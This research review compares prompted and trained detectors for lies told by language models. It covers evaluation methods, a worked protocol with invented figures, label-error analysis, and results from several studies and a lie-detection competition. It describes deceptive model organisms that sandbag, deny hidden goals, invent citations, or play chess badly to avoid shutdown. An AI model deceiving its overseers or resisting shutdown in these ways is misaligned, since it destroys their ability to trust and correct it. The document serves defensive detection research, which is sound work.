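The recommendation to test several wordings of each prompt, known as multi-prompt evaluation, comes from *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi et al., 2024). Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) followed it in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, where they compared four ways of getting a model to decide between answering and refusing. They wrote three versions of each prompt with the same meaning and compared the averages, so that a lucky phrase was less likely to decide the result.

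An average is suitable for comparing methods but doesn't show how much a user risks by picking one wording. To convey prompt spread, a paper can report four figures on the test set:

- the default prompt, fixed before any testing, which shows what to expect without tuning
- the median over all prompts, which shows what a typical wording achieves
- the range, from the worst prompt to the best
- the prompt chosen on the development set, which shows what tuning achieves

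The range of scores across prompts grows with the number of prompts tried. If the scores of possible wordings follow a normal curve, the expected range is about 1.7 standard deviations for three prompts and 3.7 for twenty. A paper should therefore report the number of prompts next to the range, and should not use the top score as the prompt's result.

The performance of trained detectors also varies with their settings. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different settings and found that the pair of system prompts used in training explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. The choice of layer explained 2.7%, though they compared only three layers. A probe can thus be as sensitive to wording as a prompt is, though the wording affects the probe through its training data. The probe's default, median, range and chosen version belong in the same table as the prompt's.

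Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting results as a function of the search budget. The researcher takes the development scores of all N configurations, sorted from lowest to highest as v₁ to v_N, and calculates the expected best score of k random draws:

expected best of k = Σ vᵢ × [ (i/N)ᵏ − ((i − 1)/N)ᵏ ]

For four prompts with AUROCs of 0.76, 0.78, 0.80 and 0.84, the expected best AUROC when drawing at random with replacement is 0.795 for one draw, 0.811 for two and 0.826 for four. Plotting this value against the number of draws for each method lets a reader compare five prompts with five probes, even if the researcher tried 300 probes. The scores still come from the development set, so the curve shows the effect of searching but doesn't estimate performance on new data.

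The researcher can measure uncertainty in the difference between two detectors with the paired bootstrap, which redraws the test transcripts in the same way as for two wordings. Each round scores both detectors on the same draw, and the middle 95% of the differences from 10,000 rounds gives an interval. Sharing the draw matters because an unusually easy set of transcripts raises both scores, and the effect partly cancels. If several transcripts come from one question, each draw should include or exclude them together. The interval treats the chosen prompt and probe as fixed, so it leaves out the uncertainty about which ones would have been chosen with another development set.

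### A worked protocol

Suppose a researcher has 600 labelled transcripts of a model's own statements, half of them lies, and wants to know whether a probe detects the lies better than a prompt. The researcher lets both methods use labels from the task. The results below are invented.

1. **Split the data.** The researcher sets aside 300 transcripts to fit, 100 to choose and 200 to test, each half lies and half truths. Transcripts from the same question stay in the same part.

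2. **List the configurations in advance.** For the probe, five layers, two pooling methods and two strengths of regularisation make 20. For the prompt, ten wordings, each with and without eight solved examples, also make 20. One configuration on each side is the default.

3. **Fit.** Each probe learns from the 300 transcripts. The solved examples come from the same 300, and the researcher may read the rest to improve the wordings before the list is final.

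4. **Choose.** The researcher scores all 40 configurations on the 100 transcripts and keeps the prompt and the probe with the highest AUROC.

5. **Set the thresholds.** The 100 transcripts include 50 truths. By Gao's formula, that is too few to guarantee a false positive rate of 5% but enough for 10%. The rule is to flag anything that scores higher than the second-highest truth, which keeps the true rate below about 9% with 95% confidence.

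6. **Test.** The researcher runs all 40 configurations on the 200 test transcripts, but the choices from steps 4 and 5 stand.

The guarantee in step 5 is only approximate, because the same ground-truth labels helped to choose the configurations. It would be cleaner to choose them by cross-validation within the 300 transcripts, as Wiryadi did for the probes, and keep the 100 for setting the thresholds. Trying equal numbers of configurations doesn't guarantee equally broad searches, because probes on neighbouring layers may be nearly identical, while ten prompt wordings can differ a great deal. The paper should therefore list every configuration tried.

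The test gives these results:

| | Prompts | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Default, AUROC | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Median of 20 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Range of 20 | 0.70–0.84 | 0.66–0.87 |
| Chosen configuration | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| The same configuration on the 100 transcripts | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Lies caught by the chosen configuration | 28 of 100 | 55 of 100 |
| Truths flagged by the chosen configuration | 3 of 100 | 9 of 100 |

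In a fair comparison, the probe leads by 0.85 − 0.82 = 0.03. Comparing the best probe with the default prompt would widen that lead to 0.08, while comparing the best prompt with the default probe would put the prompt ahead by 0.02. The chosen configurations scored 0.05 lower on the test set than on the development set, close to the inflation of about 0.06 that the formula for selection error predicts for 20 configurations with moderately correlated errors.

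Each test AUROC has a standard error of about 0.03. If the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, their difference also has a standard error of about 0.03, and its 95% interval runs from −0.03 to +0.09, so the researcher can't yet say which method is better. If the difference stayed at 0.03, the researcher would need about 700 test transcripts for the interval to exclude zero.

The probe seems to catch almost twice as many lies as the prompt, but it also flags three times as many truths. If the researcher lowers the prompt's threshold until it flags nine truths, as the probe does, the prompt catches 48 lies and the gap shrinks from 27 to 7. This adjustment uses the test labels, so the figure of 48 only helps to explain the gap and is not a result the prompt achieved.

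For the comparison without labels from the task, the 300 and the 100 transcripts must come from other kinds of lies. The researcher might fit on lies about trivia, choose on lies told in role-play, and test on denials of a hidden goal. The researcher can set the threshold using ordinary replies, assuming they are honest, as in Cooney and colleagues' study. That assumption is not quite true. Most of Wang and colleagues' prompted detectors flagged around 5% of ordinary replies, and some of the flagged replies did contain errors, so some apparent false positives may be correct detections.

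## What comparisons with trained detectors have found

Several groups have tested prompts against trained lie detectors since late 2025, but none met all six conditions for a fair comparison. Wang and colleagues put most of their effort into training models to be honest and little into probes. Cooney and colleagues and Hopkins and colleagues tuned their trained detectors far more than their prompts. In July 2026, teams competed to detect lies in Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest*. One of the leading teams, from the research group EleutherAI, worked mainly on prompts.

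| | Prompts | Trained detectors | More tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One main prompt and a few variants | Many versions of honesty training; probes only in early tests | Honesty training |
| Cooney and colleagues | One prompt for an outside judge | A search over layers, classifier types and other settings for each model | Trained detectors |
| Hopkins and colleagues | Four prompts | About 5,000 labelled examples per run | Trained detectors |
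| EleutherAI | A judging procedure revised over a month | More than ten linear probes | Prompts |

### Asking without labels from the task

Wang and colleagues compared methods in five settings where none could use labels from the task. Simply asking the model averaged an AUROC of 0.82, and the best method averaged 0.88. The best method also prompts a model, but one that has had extra training in honesty.

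For this training, the researchers generated about 10,000 system prompts that push a model to deceive, and paired them with honest replies. In half the examples, a user asks whether the model has deceptive instructions, and the model admits it does. In the other half, the model has already misled the user, for instance by telling a driver that grinding brakes are safe, and admits this when asked. Training on the second kind alone gave the best lie detection, perhaps because confessing to an earlier lie is closest to the task.

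At a threshold of 50, the model caught substantially more lies after honesty training than with prompting alone, and its precision was nearly as high. The AUROC rose only modestly, so part of this gain may come from higher scores overall rather than better ranking. Wang and colleagues also tried adding a direction associated with honesty to the model's activations while it classified statements. The average AUROC was 0.54, far worse than when they just asked the model.

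Wang and colleagues tested probes on a much smaller scale. They first tried to replicate a result from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who had trained a probe on replies to instructions to be honest or dishonest and tested it on lies told in role-play. The original probe, on Llama 3.3 70B, had an AUROC of 0.964. The closest equivalent on Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 0.696. Reading only the last token and searching over layers and regularisation strengths raised this to 0.816, which is probably a little too high because it is the best result of a search scored on the test data.

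The probes also did poorly on the model with a hidden goal, and the researchers dropped them without computing an average over the five settings to compare with 0.82. Most of the settings also use models based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the probes read Haiku 3.5. Wang and colleagues warn that methods with negative results might work better with dedicated development. Their study is good evidence that asking is hard to beat when nobody can label the lies, but it provides little evidence of how well a carefully developed probe would do.

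### Kinds of lies absent from training

A trained detector can learn features specific to one kind of lie. Hopkins and colleagues tested for this in August 2026 with roughly 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. The examples cover 12 settings, including a chess program that plays badly to avoid a shutdown and a spokesperson who denies a public fact. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-3 models on half of the lie types and tested them on both halves, with equal numbers of lies and truths.

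Fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the lie types used in training. On other lie types, AUROC stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than a prompted model without fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and neither longer training nor a wider mix of lies eliminated the difference between the two groups.

Detectors worked better on new kinds of lies when these superficially resembled the lies in their training data. A detector trained on a task where the model falsely denies an ability did well on the chess setting, where the model also pretends to be less able than it is. A detector trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. Hardly any detector trained on other kinds of lies could catch deliberate underperformance.

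The detectors were trained on thousands of labels, with validation data used to decide when to stop, while Hopkins and colleagues report no search for better prompts. This unequal tuning favored the detectors, so it can't explain why the prompts roughly matched them on new kinds of lies. It might explain some of the detectors' lead on familiar kinds of lies, but probably not all of a gap as wide as 0.35.

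Hopkins and colleagues also report that larger prompted models often beat the fine-tuned detectors. The models in this comparison differ as well as the methods, since Qwen3-235B has almost nine times as many parameters as the largest fine-tuned Gemma model. Fine-tuning the larger model might have shown whether the model or the method made the difference, but its prompted AUROC was already 0.98 to 0.99, which left too little room to measure an improvement.

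Liars' Bench, a collection of test sets released in November 2025, had already pointed to the same weakness. According to *Literature Review*, a summary of the Liars' Bench paper, it contains 72,863 examples in seven datasets from four open-weight models (Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The datasets differ in what the model lies about (the world or itself) and why it lies (an instruction or a tendency acquired in training). The benchmark's creators tested self-evaluation, outside judges and probes, and all of them struggled to generalise.

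Outside judges did worst on lies about the model's own knowledge. If a model denies knowing how to carry out a dangerous procedure, the judge cannot tell from the transcript whether the denial is true. Probes trained on instructed lies missed many lies of other kinds. Cooney and colleagues report that activation probes and classifiers based on unrelated questions had near-chance balanced accuracy in many of the settings.

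Moustafa and colleagues also reported AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, for Mistral Small 3.1 on four of the datasets. The ranking was poor too, so a wrong threshold alone doesn't explain why balanced accuracy was near chance. Six kinds of probe trained on other data averaged between 0.41 and 0.48. They did better when the model was instructed to convince the user of something false, where a logistic probe on a deep layer reached 0.84. On denials of dangerous knowledge, all six had AUROCs of only 0.12 to 0.19 at that layer, which means they usually scored lies lower than honest replies.

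One possible reason is that such a denial sounds cautious, like an honest refusal. The best layer also depends on the kind of lie. On multiple-choice questions with a harmful purpose, the logistic probe scored 0.64 at an early layer and 0.31 at the deeper one, although the deeper layer was better on instructed lies. Tuning on one kind of lie could therefore select the wrong layer for another. Moustafa and colleagues' main results include no prompted baseline, so they show how badly probes transfer but not whether prompting the model would have worked better.

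### Prompted lies and trained lies

A model can also lie because of its training, with no instruction in the conversation. In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues compared detectors on both trained and prompted lies. For prompted lies, they ran four detectors on Varied Deception with 31 open-weight models of 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. So the poor early probe results on Claude Haiku 3.5 don't seem to reflect a general rule that lies by more capable models are harder to detect.

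For trained lies, the researchers made 13 model organisms from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Each organism has one of seven hidden behaviours and denies it when asked. Some invent citations in answers about AI safety, for example, and others deliberately fail mathematics questions in English. These are the balanced accuracies:

| Detector | Prompted lies, median | Prompted lies, Qwen 3.5 27B | Prompted lies, Qwen 3.6 27B | Model organisms, median |
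|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Outside judge | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

Cooney and colleagues present the medians for the three trained detectors as results for the two Qwen models, but the per-model results don't fit this description. The medians for the two probes match those for the full set of models. The judge's median of 0.95 comes from the same per-model results. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.93 and 0.88 on the two Qwen models, so its drop to 0.65 is larger than the comparison with 0.81 suggests. The drop for the unrelated-questions classifier is smaller than it appears.

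AUROC also fell, from 0.91 to 0.75 for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe, from 0.87 to 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe, and from 0.93 to 0.62 for the unrelated-questions classifier. The two probes ended with the same median AUROC, but the Did-You-Lie probe's balanced accuracy was 0.13 higher. Much of its apparent advantage on the model organisms may therefore come from a better threshold.

The trained detectors might have failed because the lies came from training, or because they were about unfamiliar subjects. Cooney and colleagues tested these explanations on one behaviour, in which the model assumes the user's gender but denies knowing it. They gave Qwen 3.5 27B a system prompt describing this behaviour, without further training. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe and the unrelated-questions classifier were still near chance, with balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51, so they fail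 on this kind of lie even when it comes from a prompt. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85, which suggests that its accuracy had dropped because the lie was trained into the model.

The trained detectors again had more tuning. The researchers fitted them separately to each model, including each model organism, and chose their settings on the 3,000 tuning samples from Varied Deception. Tuning on these samples helps with prompted lies about trivia, but the samples contain no trained lies. Fitting Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe to more varied examples from Natarajan and colleagues didn't help, even on prompted lies, where the median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

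GPT-5.5 Pro, the outside judge, had a single prompt. The prompt defined a lie as a statement that contradicts what the assistant believes, and excluded honest mistakes and evasive answers. The judge had to work out the belief before comparing it with the reply. Its score of 0.82 favors prompting, but the judge could read reasoning traces that the researchers had selected because they showed the hidden belief. The score is therefore closer to an upper limit for detecting lies that leave a written sign than to an estimate for trained lies in general. It also provides little evidence about self-evaluation, which was not among the four detectors.

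### A competition between prompts and probes

*Aletheia's Quest* had separate tracks for detectors with and without access to a model's internals. Northeastern University, the National Deep Inference Fabric and Cadenza Labs organised it. The tested models came from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super families and had 27 to 120 billion parameters. Some had extra training that changed how they lied. In the track without internals, a detector could question the tested model and use Qwen 3.5 9B as a trusted judge.

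Nineteen teams submitted detectors to public leaderboards based on two validation sets, Iris and Notus. EleutherAI published the scores of the organisers' baselines next to its own. Here they are as mean AUROCs over the three model families:

| Detector | Iris | Notus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: trusted judge | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
| Baseline: self-evaluation | 0.503 | 0.524 | 0.513 |
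| Baseline: unrelated questions | 0.587 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| Baseline: three activation probes | 0.561–0.746 | 0.523–0.569 | 0.565–0.644 |
| EleutherAI without internals | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
| EleutherAI with internals | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

Iris was nearly solved from the start, so Notus is the more informative set. EleutherAI raised the trusted judge's score on Notus from 0.556 to 0.885 by changing how it used the judge. The judge first answers the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply. It then rewrites the reply as a plain list of claims, which strips out persona and hedging. Finally, it decides twice whether the reply is honest or deceptive, with the order of the two options swapped to cancel out any preference for a position. A comparison that used only the baseline judge would have greatly underestimated what the same small model could do.

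The low score for self-evaluation may be similarly misleading. In its detector with internals, EleutherAI also asks the suspect model about its own conversation, but in a new context and as though it were auditing someone else. EleutherAI compares the probabilities of "no" and "yes" instead of using the written verdict, and gives this score the same weight as the trusted judge's. It doesn't report how well the self-evaluation works alone, but it found that asking a model to judge its own conversations as if another model had produced them was highly effective for Qwen 3.5 27B and did not work for Gemma or Nemotron.

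The baseline's 0.513 and the 0.82 of Wang and colleagues measure different things, because the models, the lies and the prompts all differ. A developer can't assume from self-evaluation's success with Claude, or from the failure of one baseline prompt, that a new model will give the same result.

The probes varied even more between models. On Iris, a baseline probe that uses a follow-up question scored 0.989 for Qwen but 0.479 for Nemotron. Of the 23 development datasets that EleutherAI lists, 19 came from Qwen models and one from Nemotron. This imbalance may explain part of the gap if the organisers trained their probes on similar data.

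EleutherAI's own probes often did well on development data and then dropped to chance on the leaderboard. After the competition, the team tested five of them on a wider collection of datasets, and each ranked lies significantly below honest replies on at least one. The final detector uses a probe only if the transcript contains tool calls and the judge finds no claims it can check.

On the last day, the team SAIN Groningen took the lead on both leaderboards, with AUROCs of about 0.97 with internals and 0.95 without. EleutherAI later learned that SAIN had combined extensive prompting with a fine-tuned model that needed only one pass over each transcript. Because the best validation scores came from using both prompting and training, they do not show that either is better alone.

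When EleutherAI wrote its account, it was still unknown how well these scores would hold up on new data, because the final ranking depends on private test data. Teams had many chances to overfit, since they could submit a new detector every 30 minutes, and EleutherAI tried about 290 detector modules in a month. With 400 transcripts for each of the six combinations of model and dataset, half of them lies, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error of about 0.005 for a mean AUROC near 0.945. SAIN's lead of roughly 0.025 is much larger than that, but differences of a few thousandths between submissions could easily be noise. EleutherAI had reached the same conclusion near the end and switched to testing its detectors on 28 other sets of examples.

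A good validation score may also depend on the questions. To see how a judge could catch false denials of knowledge, EleutherAI chose 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. It then gave every question the same reply, in which the model says it doesn't know. Nothing in the replies separates lies from truths, yet three judges reached AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Checking whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer the question predicted the label even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82.

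The judges apparently used their own knowledge to guess what Gemma had learned. This works for trivia because language models learn from much of the same text. It should work less well if the suspect model has learned far more than the judge, and not at all if the lie is about a private goal.

### Errors in the labels

All these scores measure agreement with labels, and some of the labels are wrong. Suppose a share α of the statements labelled as lies are honest, and a share β of those labelled as honest are lies. If the errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, then:

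measured AUROC = ½ + (1 − α − β) × (true AUROC − ½)

With 10% errors in each group, a true AUROC of 0.95 appears as 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.86. Balanced accuracy shrinks towards 0.5 by the same factor. Random errors therefore make good detectors look worse and narrow the gap between good and poor ones.

GPT-5 reviewed Hopkins and colleagues' labels and changed about a quarter of them. It changed 46% of the labels for self-sycophancy, in which a model judges a claim more kindly when the prompt presents it as the model's own. The new labels are better but still imperfect. One of the researchers labelled 65 examples by hand, and GPT-5 agreed with her on 53 (82%). Agreement ranged from 100% for sycophancy to 60% for games.

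If 18% of the labels are wrong, with the errors spread evenly over lies and truths, a perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of only 0.82. The fine-tuned detectors reached 0.95 on familiar lie types. They therefore seem to have learned some of GPT-5's labelling errors along with the difference between lies and truths, though the sample is too small to be sure and the human labels could be wrong too. Learning these errors can raise a trained detector's score when the training and test labels share them, but not on lie types where GPT-5 errs differently. Part of the drop from 0.95 to between 0.70 and 0.75 could therefore come from the labels. A prompted model has had no chance to learn the errors, unless its prompt contains the labelling rules.

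Cooney and colleagues found similar problems in the part of Liars' Bench where a model answers multiple-choice questions for a user with a harmful purpose. They asked a model trained not to refuse whether it agreed with the answers marked correct. For Llama 3.3 70B, it disagreed on 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. If every disagreement meant a wrong label, a perfect detector would score about 0.77. The true limit is probably higher, because a model that believes a wrong answer and then contradicts it is still lying. Wang and colleagues' version of this setting seems to have far fewer labelling problems. The same check flagged one label as wrong, though Cooney and colleagues thought that label was correct. It also flagged 15 questions as possibly ambiguous.

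Other disagreements are about what counts as a lie. EleutherAI cites a reply that places Ankara in Turkey, warns that the next answer will be deceptive, and then places Ankara in Luxembourg. Liars' Bench labels the reply a lie because it contains a statement the model believes to be false. But the reply misleads nobody, so a model that calls it honest may just be using the everyday meaning of "honest".

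### Whether the models hold the beliefs they deny

A detector cannot find a lie if the model believes what it says. Wang and colleagues count a false statement as a lie if the model generally knows better, even if it was confused at the time. Cooney and colleagues require the model to hold the contrary belief in the context where it lies. The definitions can differ on the model that solves mathematics problems badly unless it sees a password. If it is merely confused without the password, its wrong answers are lies by the first definition and mistakes by the second.

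Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the password-locked model may believe its wrong answers, or may have no settled belief. But they note that training it in general honesty, on data unrelated to mathematics, improves the answers it gives without the password. That training can't have taught it the mathematics, so it must have known more than its answers showed.

Role-play may also change what a model believes. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a detector trained on role-play examples would then learn to detect a change of context, which could explain why detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play.

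Cooney and colleagues reviewed how the creators of seven open-weight families of model organisms had checked for beliefs. For three families, including one of password-locked models, the creators had confirmed only that the models behaved as intended. In three others, the models could have learned to match inputs with outputs without holding any belief that contradicts what they say.

The seventh family, in which the model secretly assumes the user's gender, had the best evidence because its creators tested the assumption on questions where gender matters but nobody asks about it. Cooney and colleagues tested it further with tasks such as translating "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, where the form of the adjective depends on the speaker's gender. One published model, trained to assume the user is a woman, assumed a man in 23% of cases. Another, trained to assume the user is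 a man, assumed a man in only 49% of cases.

Their own versions did better on these tasks, at 60% for the models based on Qwen 3.5 and 78% for those based on Qwen 3.6. The models that deliberately fail at mathematics mentioned their plan to fail in their reasoning on 94% of new problems. We shouldn't expect a rate of 100%, since a model can often give an acceptable answer without using the hidden belief. Still, the model may not have held that belief when it gave some of the replies labelled as lies.

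To prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says, a researcher has to detect the belief, which is already a form of lie detection. Test sets with better verification therefore leave out lies that no current method can expose, which are the ones a developer would most want to know about.

Asking a model about its own training is even less reliable if the model doesn't know the answer. Cooney and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions of Llama 3.3 70B and a version of it trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score replies during training. Both versions answered yes to "Do you have a hidden objective?" and no to "Do you have a secret objective?". The ordinary model has no such objective, so its yes was false. The trained version gave the incriminating answer to only 3 of the 11 questions printed in the paper for which that answer was correct. Its eight denials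 are lies only if it knows how training changed it, and answers that change between "hidden" and "secret" are poor evidence that it does.
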